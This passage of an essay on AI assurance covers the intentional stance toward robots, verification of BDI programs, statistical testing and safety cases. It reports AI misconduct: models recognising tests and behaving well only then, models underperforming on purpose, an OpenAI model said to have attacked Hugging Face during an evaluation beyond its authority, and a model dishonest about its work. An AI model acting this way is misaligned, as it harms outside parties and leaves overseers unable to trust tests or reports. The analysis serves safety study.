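2. She writes a robot program that runs this search with the robot standing still and, if the search ever stops, orders the robot over the edge.
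3. She gives the robot program to the checker. Since the order comes only if the search stops, the checker's answer tells her whether the search will ever stop.

So the checker could determine whether any given program will ever stop. But no procedure can do that, a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936. If there were such a procedure, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite, running for ever if the answer was "it stops" and stopping otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about that program.

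The theorem also applies to rationality. Whether a program always chooses the best available action is a question about what it does, so no general procedure can separate the programs that choose rationally from the rest.

However, the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about a particular program. Suppose only one instruction in the robot's program can drive the wheels forward, and it runs only if the edge sensor has just reported solid floor. An engineer can prove in a few lines that the program never orders the robot forward when the sensor reports a drop, however complicated the rest of the code is. A general checker is also possible if it may sometimes answer "don't know". Engineers can then keep their programs simple enough for the checker to give a definite answer.

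Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real robot has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a checker could examine them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, so in practice engineers still have to reason from the structure of the program.

### What people expect of robots

Most people who encounter a machine at home or on the road will never see its code, so researchers have studied whether people take the intentional stance towards robots, as they do towards one another.

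Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, developed InStance, a questionnaire with 34 scenarios, each illustrated by three photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scenario, iCub is playing cards and leans towards its opponent's hand while he is looking away. Participants moved a slider between two descriptions, in this case that iCub was trying to cheat and that it had briefly lost its balance. A score of 0 meant a completely mechanical explanation and 100 a completely mental one.

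The 106 participants, all Italian speakers, gave an average score of 40.73. Averages for individual scenarios ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, so people's explanations depended heavily on what the robot seemed to be doing. Participants also differed. Of the 89 with no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above.

Marchesi and colleagues stress that the overall average was significantly above 0. This is a weak test, because the average would be near 0 only if nearly everyone pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end nearly every time. The range across scenarios is better evidence that people sometimes prefer mental explanations.

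Chaminade, Rosset and colleagues (2012), in *How do we think machines think?*, looked for the intentional stance in the brain. They analysed scans of 18 young men playing rock-paper-scissors, a game in which, as in matching pennies, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random. Each man believed he was playing in turn against one of the experimenters, a small humanoid robot whose program took account of earlier games, and a computer that chose at random. The researchers encouraged the men to look for a strategy against the experimenter and the robot, but told them no strategy could beat the random computer. In fact, a script fixed every result in advance, with the same wins and losses against each opponent, so that only the men's beliefs about their opponents differed.

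The medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, brain regions associated with thinking about other people's mental states, were more active when the men thought they were playing the experimenter than when they thought they were playing the random computer. Playing the robot produced no significant increase in either region. In regions associated with attention and planning, activity against the robot was between the levels for the other two opponents.

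Chaminade and colleagues conclude that the men didn't take the intentional stance towards the robot. But the study had only 18 players, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. The result may also depend on the robot. *Beyond human-likeness*, a later study, used the same game with a humanoid robot, a non-humanoid robot and a computer. It reports that how social a robot seems influences whether people attribute mental states to it more than how human it looks.

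A smaller finding from the 2012 experiment is more directly relevant to prediction. Twelve of the men filled in a questionnaire afterwards and rated their strategy against the experimenter as more effective than their strategy against the random computer. Since the results were scripted, no strategy had any effect. Their confidence apparently came from what the researchers had told them about the opponents, not from how the games had gone.

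### A mind without good sense

Datteri argues that studies like these measure only half of the intentional stance. They test whether people attribute mental states to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on those states, and he holds that people can do either without the other. Two people who think that iCub wants to cheat would put the slider in the same place, but one might expect it to wait until its opponent looks away, while the other might expect it to lean over while the opponent is watching.

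Newer studies don't fully solve this problem. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) still asks people to choose between mental and mechanical descriptions. *Repetitive Robot Behavior Impacts Perception of Intentionality and Gaze-Related Attentional Orienting* also asked people how well they could predict iCub's actions. Their answers measure confidence in their predictions, but two equally confident people can expect opposite things.

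Datteri also doubts that the two kinds of description are opposites. In one of the questionnaire's mechanical descriptions, iCub tracked a girl's hand movements. But to track a hand, a robot needs some internal record of where the hand is, which is already close to a mental state. The questionnaire's development supports his doubt. When Marchesi and colleagues asked 14 philosophy graduates to rate draft sentences from 0 (totally mechanical) to 10 (totally mental), the sentences meant to be mechanical averaged 4.3, and the researchers rewrote 15 pairs.

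Researchers already have a method for studying expectations of rational action, but it was designed for infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed one-year-olds a ball travelling from one point to another. For one group, the ball curved around an obstacle in its way. For the other, the ball took the same curved path, but the obstacle stood behind the ball and blocked nothing. The researchers then removed the obstacle and showed both groups a straight path and the curved one.

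Datteri reports that the infants who had seen the ball go round the obstacle were more surprised by the curved path than by the straight one, even though they had watched the curved path repeatedly and the straight path was new. If they had simply expected the ball to repeat its past movements, the straight path should have surprised them more. They seem to have expected it to take the shortest available route to its goal.

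Later experiments support this interpretation. *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* reports that 24 one-year-olds looked longer when a character took an unnecessary detour than when it went straight to its goal. The data were about 324 times as likely if infants expect efficient action as if they don't. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review, describes infants of six to eight months who looked longer at someone needlessly moving objects out of the way than at an arm bending around an obstacle in a way no real arm could.

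Datteri thinks that the original experiment tests for both halves of the intentional stance. However, *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), a follow-up to that research, argues that infants first understand actions without attributing mental states, by connecting only a goal, an action and the obstacles in the way. If so, infants expect rational action before they think of anything as having a mind, which supports Datteri's claim that the two are separate.

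Researchers could adapt the method to test what adults expect of robots. They might show people a robot vacuum cleaner going round a chair on its way to the dock, then remove the chair and ask them to draw the robot's next path. People who draw a straight line expect the robot to adjust its actions to its goal, while those who draw the old curve expect it to repeat a routine, whatever they have said about what it wants.

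### At the crossing

Datteri's main example of why this matters is a pedestrian who has begun to cross a street as an automated car approaches. She has to decide whether to keep going or step back. Even if she believes the car wants to avoid hurting her, what she should expect it to do depends on how she thinks that desire affects its driving.

| How she thinks the car works | What she expects |
|---|---|
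| It acts rationally on its desire | It will stop for her |
| It has the desire but sometimes acts irrationally | It will probably stop |
| It follows a fixed rule, such as "stop for anyone on a marked crossing" | It will stop on the crossing, but perhaps not ten metres away |

A questionnaire about the car's mental states would give the same result in all three cases. Yet whether she crosses could depend on the difference between "it will stop" and "it will probably stop". If being hit would be a million times as bad for her as waiting, it makes sense to keep going only if the chance that the car won't stop is less than one in a million.

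Even a perfectly rational car may hit a pedestrian if it hasn't detected her. She knows she is standing in the road, so she can easily assume that the car has detected her. To predict what it will do, she also needs to know what its sensors can pick up in the rain or behind a parked van, and she can't work that out by imagining herself in its place.

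## What assurance can be had about machines that act among people?

The pedestrian at the crossing has only a few seconds and can't examine the car's sensors or program, so she has to rely on people who examined them before the car reached the road. They can give her *assurance*, which is confidence that the car will stay within stated limits, justified by evidence that others can check.

Engineers can seek assurance by proving properties of a machine's program, by testing the machine many times, or by designing it so that it has a reason to let people correct it. Each method works only for a certain kind of machine.

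### Proving what a robot will choose

Some programs store their beliefs, goals and plans as separate items that an engineer can read. Computer scientists call this design BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020) traces it to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. A program of this kind for the robot vacuum cleaner might contain the goal of cleaning the landing and two plans for reaching it:

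- If there is floor ahead, drive forward.
- If there is an edge ahead, turn round.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, verify such programs by *model checking*, in which software works through every possible run of a program and checks each one against a requirement written in logic. The requirement they consider most crucial is that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

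1. The engineers list everything the sensors can report to the program. If the robot has two edge sensors and each can report "floor" or "edge", there are four combinations.
2. The checker tries all four, then all four again after each of those, and so on. After ten steps there are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million. But the program has a limited number of different states, so the checker can stop following a sequence once it reaches a state it has already examined.
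3. In every state, the checker looks for an order to drive forward combined with a stored belief that there is an edge ahead. If no state contains both, the engineers have their proof.

The proof holds whatever the landing looks like, even if a sensor gives nonsensical readings. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because the proof concerns a single program.

However, the proof covers the robot's choice and not the truth of its belief. In the notation that Dennis and colleagues use, people would like a proof of

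□ ¬bad,

which means that at every future moment nothing bad happens. The engineers prove instead that

□ B ¬bad,

which means that at every future moment the agent *believes* that nothing bad happens. Suppose the top stair is so dark and shiny that both sensors report floor. The robot believes there is floor ahead, drives forward and falls, without ever having chosen anything it believed to be unsafe.

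The exact wording of the requirement also matters. A robot with no beliefs about edges meets the requirement never to choose what it believes to be unsafe, because it doesn't believe that anything is unsafe. The formula is stricter than this wording because it requires the robot to believe that its course is safe.

One of the paper's examples is a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. The engineers require that if the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it eventually either believes the person is free or intends to free them. A robot could meet this requirement without rescuing anyone, by wrongly believing the person is free or by continuing to intend a rescue it never completes.

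Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees concern a system's decisions and not its effects on the world. A proof about effects would need a model of the world, and the model's assumptions would be hidden from users. The researchers prefer to add such assumptions openly. If engineers assume that the sensors always report an edge when there is one, they can prove that the program never directs the robot over an edge, and everyone can see which assumption needs testing.

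This kind of proof requires that the machine's beliefs, goals and plans can be inspected, but not that the machine understands them. The proof still holds if Searle is right and the stored string for "edge ahead" means nothing to the robot. But the programmers have done much of the thinking in advance. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* explains that BDI languages typically rely on plans that a programmer has supplied, and that the running program only selects one that suits the situation.

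A language model contains no such list of plans. Engineers can put a small verified program between the model and its tools to block certain commands. The proof then covers that program, not the model, and the program protects people only from commands it can recognise as dangerous.

### Three million clean runs

Testers don't need to read the program at all. Suppose the robot has some unknown probability p of failing on each run. The chance that it succeeds on all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were so large that this chance was below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so testers who see a clean record can rule out such values with 95 per cent confidence. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

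(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300 clean runs, testers can say that the robot fails less than about once in a hundred runs. The pedestrian wanted a chance of failure below one in a million, which takes about three million clean runs to show. At one run a minute, that would take one machine almost six years, or a hundred machines about three weeks. If one run fails, the testers need about 4.7 million runs in total to show the same thing.

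The rule also requires the runs to be independent and representative of ordinary use. A million runs on the same landing in the same light are closer to one trial than to a million, and they provide little evidence of how the machine would behave in a house with dark, shiny stairs. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the engineers change the program.

A more serious difficulty arises if the machine can tell a test from ordinary use. Suppose it recognises a fraction d of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the remaining tests it fails as often as it would in someone's home. Its failure rate under test is then (1 − d)p, so a clean record shows only that

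p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − d)).

| Share of tests the machine recognises | What three million clean runs establish |
|---|---|
| None | Fails less than once in 1,000,000 runs |
| 90 per cent | Fails less than once in 100,000 runs |
| 99 per cent | Fails less than once in 10,000 runs |
| All | Nothing about ordinary use |

A machine doesn't need a mind to behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the conditions of an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only then. But a machine that can reason about how to achieve a goal, like one that underperforms on purpose, could do this without being programmed to.

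OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training AI models address this problem. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that developers track whether their models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking them. Developers could correct the bound if they knew d, but they would have to estimate d from what the model does and writes. If a model recognised a test but gave no sign of it, their estimate would be too low.

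Testers need to assume very little about a machine's inner workings, but they must assume that it treats them and the public alike. A simple robot does, because it can't tell them apart. The better a machine is at working out its own situation, the less safe this assumption is.

### The off switch

Russell proposes a design that gives the machine a reason to accept correction. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) describes the problem he wants to solve, which he calls the King Midas problem. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. People can seldom state a machine's fixed objective precisely enough to avoid such results. Russell's machine instead tries to achieve whatever its users want, while remaining uncertain what that is. He uses a game about an off switch to argue that such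 a machine would let people turn it off.

Suppose the robot finds a sheet of paper under the kitchen table. Removing it is worth 4 to the owner if it is rubbish and −6 if it is her daughter's drawing, and the robot considers both equally likely. The robot can take the paper, switch itself off, or wait and let the owner decide. If she never makes a mistake, she will let the robot continue if the paper is rubbish and switch the robot off if it is a drawing.

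| The robot's choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Take the paper | ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the owner | ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2 |

The robot does best by leaving the decision to the owner. It defers because its goal is the same as hers and she knows more about the paper, not because it has a separate rule of obedience.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever the paper is. She wrongly stops the robot from removing some of the rubbish, and wrongly lets it take some of the drawings. Waiting is then worth

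½ × 4(1 − e) + ½ × (−6e) = 2 − 5e.

If her error rate e is 0.1, waiting is still worth 1.5. At e = 0.4 waiting is worth nothing, and above that the robot does better by switching itself off without consulting her.

An overconfident robot is more dangerous than one that stops too readily, which is only a nuisance. Suppose the owner is wrong one time in ten, and let r be the robot's estimate of the probability that the paper is rubbish. Taking the paper is worth 10r − 6 and waiting is worth 4.2r − 0.6, so taking it is better once r is above about 0.93. A robot that is 95 per cent sure will therefore take the paper without asking, since it expects 3.5 from acting and 3.39 from waiting. If its confidence is justified, this serves the owner slightly better on average. But if a poor camera makes it 95 per cent sure that every sheet it finds is rubbish, it will take the drawings too.

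So the design assumes much more than proof or testing does. The machine's goal must be the owner's good, not some substitute it picked up in training. Its probabilities must fit its evidence. It must also act on its own calculations, unlike the model that worked out it should press yellow and then pressed red.

The owner must also be able to judge what the machine is about to do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a warning from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, that even a fully aligned system, one whose aims match people's intentions, could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. In the game, e would then rise towards one half, where the owner's judgement is no better than chance.

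### An agent that went beyond its task

In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the model did so while trying to complete a task. The task gave it no authority over another company's systems.

OpenAI had no list of the model's plans that it could check. Testing was no protection either, because the attack took place during an evaluation, and the evaluation itself caused the harm. Unlike the machine in Russell's game, the model didn't wait for permission.

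The attack may have been rational by the textbook definition if the model's score depended on finishing the task and did not fall when outsiders were harmed.

OpenAI responded mainly by restricting what its models can reach and monitoring them more closely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models, the most capable ones, without live internet access. The company now monitors every internal use of these models that involves tools, and it has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of their containment. The reason it gives is that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". None of these measures required deciding whether the model was a rational agent.

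### Making a case for safety

No single kind of evidence is enough for a machine of any complexity, so engineers have to combine several. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a *safety case* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

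The robot on the landing shows why the structure is useful. Suppose its makers claim that it will drive over the edge on fewer than one in a million approaches to the stairs. They could argue as follows.

1. The program never orders the robot forward if either sensor has reported an edge. The evidence is a proof.
2. As long as the wheels obey the program, the robot can therefore fall only if both sensors miss the edge.
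3. Each sensor misses fewer than one edge in a thousand. The evidence is 3,000 clean trials of each.
4. The sensors fail independently of each other. Both will therefore miss the same edge fewer than once in 1,000 × 1,000 approaches.

The makers have run 6,000 trials instead of three million, though they are now only about 90 per cent confident that both sensors meet the limit. A critic can also see that the fourth step is open to challenge, because a dark, shiny stair might fool both sensors at once. The step would then be false, and the robot could fall as often as once in a thousand approaches.

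Nobody yet knows how to complete such an argument for a frontier language model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new behaviour.

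IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's proposed safety guidelines for training frontier AI. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

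The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants attempts to break out to count as incidents even when they fail. This is a sensible addition, since an attempt that the last barrier happened to stop reveals much the same about a model as one that succeeded.

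A more basic weakness of these guidelines is that the company that writes the safety case also approves it, and loses money if it rejects it. Assurance requires evidence that others can check, and there is still very little of it. InfoCom reports a later proposal from OpenAI that developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set threshold of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, but the perplexity figures it has published come from its own internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

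Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is working on shared practices that could later inform formal standards. But its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no minimum accuracy figure. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 3,000 representative trials without an error to support a claim that a system errs less than once in a thousand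 cases.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case, lists uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, along with systems that serve as safety components of products. A system that sorts job applications is high-risk whether it reasons about the candidates or looks them up in a table.

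These rules do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. According to White & Case, they will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies time to understand the technical standards, many of which are still unfinished.

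The same regulation changed which rules apply to machines such as a robot arm that works beside people in a factory. The EU's Machinery Regulation governs the safety of these machines, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that it was moved from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. For products in Section A, safety components that use AI must meet the full set of high-risk rules. For products in Section B, the EU has to write the AI requirements into the law for that sector. Lawmakers wanted to keep the two laws from overlapping and, as EUROGIP reports, to avoid inconsistent interpretation and enforcement. As a result, the AI Act's article on accuracy won't apply directly to the robot arm, and lawmakers still have to write the rules that will replace it.

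They also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that only assists a user or improves performance no longer automatically counts as one if its failure would not endanger anyone. A program that finds the shortest route for a warehouse robot would probably not be a safety component, but one that stops the robot when somebody steps in front of it would be.

Frontier developers have separate obligations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

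### Does assurance have to wait for philosophy?

All these requirements apply to a machine whatever philosophers decide about its rationality. Wright and Sparks think something essential is therefore missing. They argue that nobody can solve the problems of aligning and controlling machines as long as engineers think of rationality as purely instrumental, a matter of finding efficient means to given ends.

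Wright and Sparks think a machine that pursues pointless ends by brilliant means isn't really intelligent. Russell's machine is an improvement because it tries to work out what its ends should be, but it does so by finding out what people want, and people sometimes want bad things. A robot that perfectly served a burglar's wishes would meet Russell's description. Wright and Sparks want machines that respond to good reasons for adopting one end over another. They add that Russell needs his machine to be uncertain but doesn't specify what kind of uncertainty it should have, whereas a machine that reflected on its ends would be uncertain as part of being intelligent. They don't require such a machine to have the freedom that Kant thought morality involves.

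The burglar's robot shows a real gap in Russell's design. But if engineers announced that they had built a machine that responds to good reasons, other people would want evidence, which would have to come from proofs, tests or an argument about the design. We would need that assurance before we could accept that the machine was rational in this fuller sense, so assurance can't depend on our accepting it first. A machine that judged ends for itself might also be harder to correct. The robot that is 95 per cent sure about the paper doesn't ask its owner, and a machine that was equally sure about right and wrong would have the same reason not to ask.

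Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as an employee who signs contracts for a company. Some legal scholars want society to treat AI agents as agents in this sense. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) reply that AI agents are fundamentally software. They use agency law to identify harms, such as an agent exceeding its authority, and then ask how engineers could prevent each one.

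Assurance is often easier to get about a machine than about a person. An employer has to rely on incentives and penalties to influence what an employee does, but an AI agent that shops online usually has to go through an API, the fixed set of requests that a shop's server will accept. One critic worries about an agent that orders a thousand pizzas, but if the server rejects any order above fifty, the agent can't place that order, whatever its beliefs or goals.

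This approach is more practical, but the Hugging Face incident shows where it can go wrong. Ordinary software doesn't search for gaps in the barriers around it. If engineers assume that an AI agent is only software, they may build barriers that would contain a web browser but not a capable model.

Engineers need many of the facts that bear on whether a machine is a rational agent, but they don't need to settle that question. They need to know whether the machine can reach a goal by means nobody foresaw, whether it can tell a test from ordinary use, and whether the reasoning it writes down guides what it does. They can investigate each of these by experiment and adjust their precautions to the results, even while philosophers disagree about whether such abilities amount to rational agency.

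### Giving reasons and taking the blame

The duty to give reasons depends partly on whether a machine is a rational agent. Dennis and colleagues want a machine to be able to report, after an accident or a near miss, what information it had and what it was trying to achieve. A robot that fell down the stairs could report that it believed there was floor ahead and was trying to clean the landing, so investigators would know to check its sensors. Desai and Riedl want AI agents to explain themselves so that users can prevent or reverse mistaken actions. For both purposes, the machine's report must be true, but the machine need not be a rational agent. thezvi quotes a newspaper report that OpenAI withheld its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because the model wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done.

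Justifying an action is different from reporting its causes. A bank clerk who refuses a loan can defend her reasons, hear the customer's objections and admit that she was wrong. If a program that refuses loans isn't subject to the standards of reason, it can't owe the customer a justification, and the whole duty falls on the bank that chose to use it. If the program is a rational agent, the customer could reasonably expect it to defend its decision and change its mind when he shows that it is wrong.

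Similarly, a company's liability for what its machine does can be settled without deciding whether the machine deserves blame. Desai and Riedl mention an Air Canada customer-service chatbot that promised a price the airline didn't want to offer. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable without needing to consider whether the chatbot understood its promise. If a human clerk had made the same promise, the airline would normally have had to pay too, but the clerk could also have deserved blame, felt guilty and apologised. Some of this might apply to a future chatbot if it were a rational agent. It would be unwise to let the airline off for that reason, because companies could then avoid liability by building machines sophisticated enough to take the blame.

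Human agents also have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own or a third party's interests ahead of the interests of the person they act for. Desai and Riedl find this duty missing from current computer science and want developers to include it when they train models. Suppose a travel program steers its users towards hotels that pay its maker a commission. If the program is merely software, the maker has been disloyal to the users, and the remedy is to change the program or fine the maker. If the program is a rational agent that knows what its users want and books the worse hotel anyway, it has been disloyal too.
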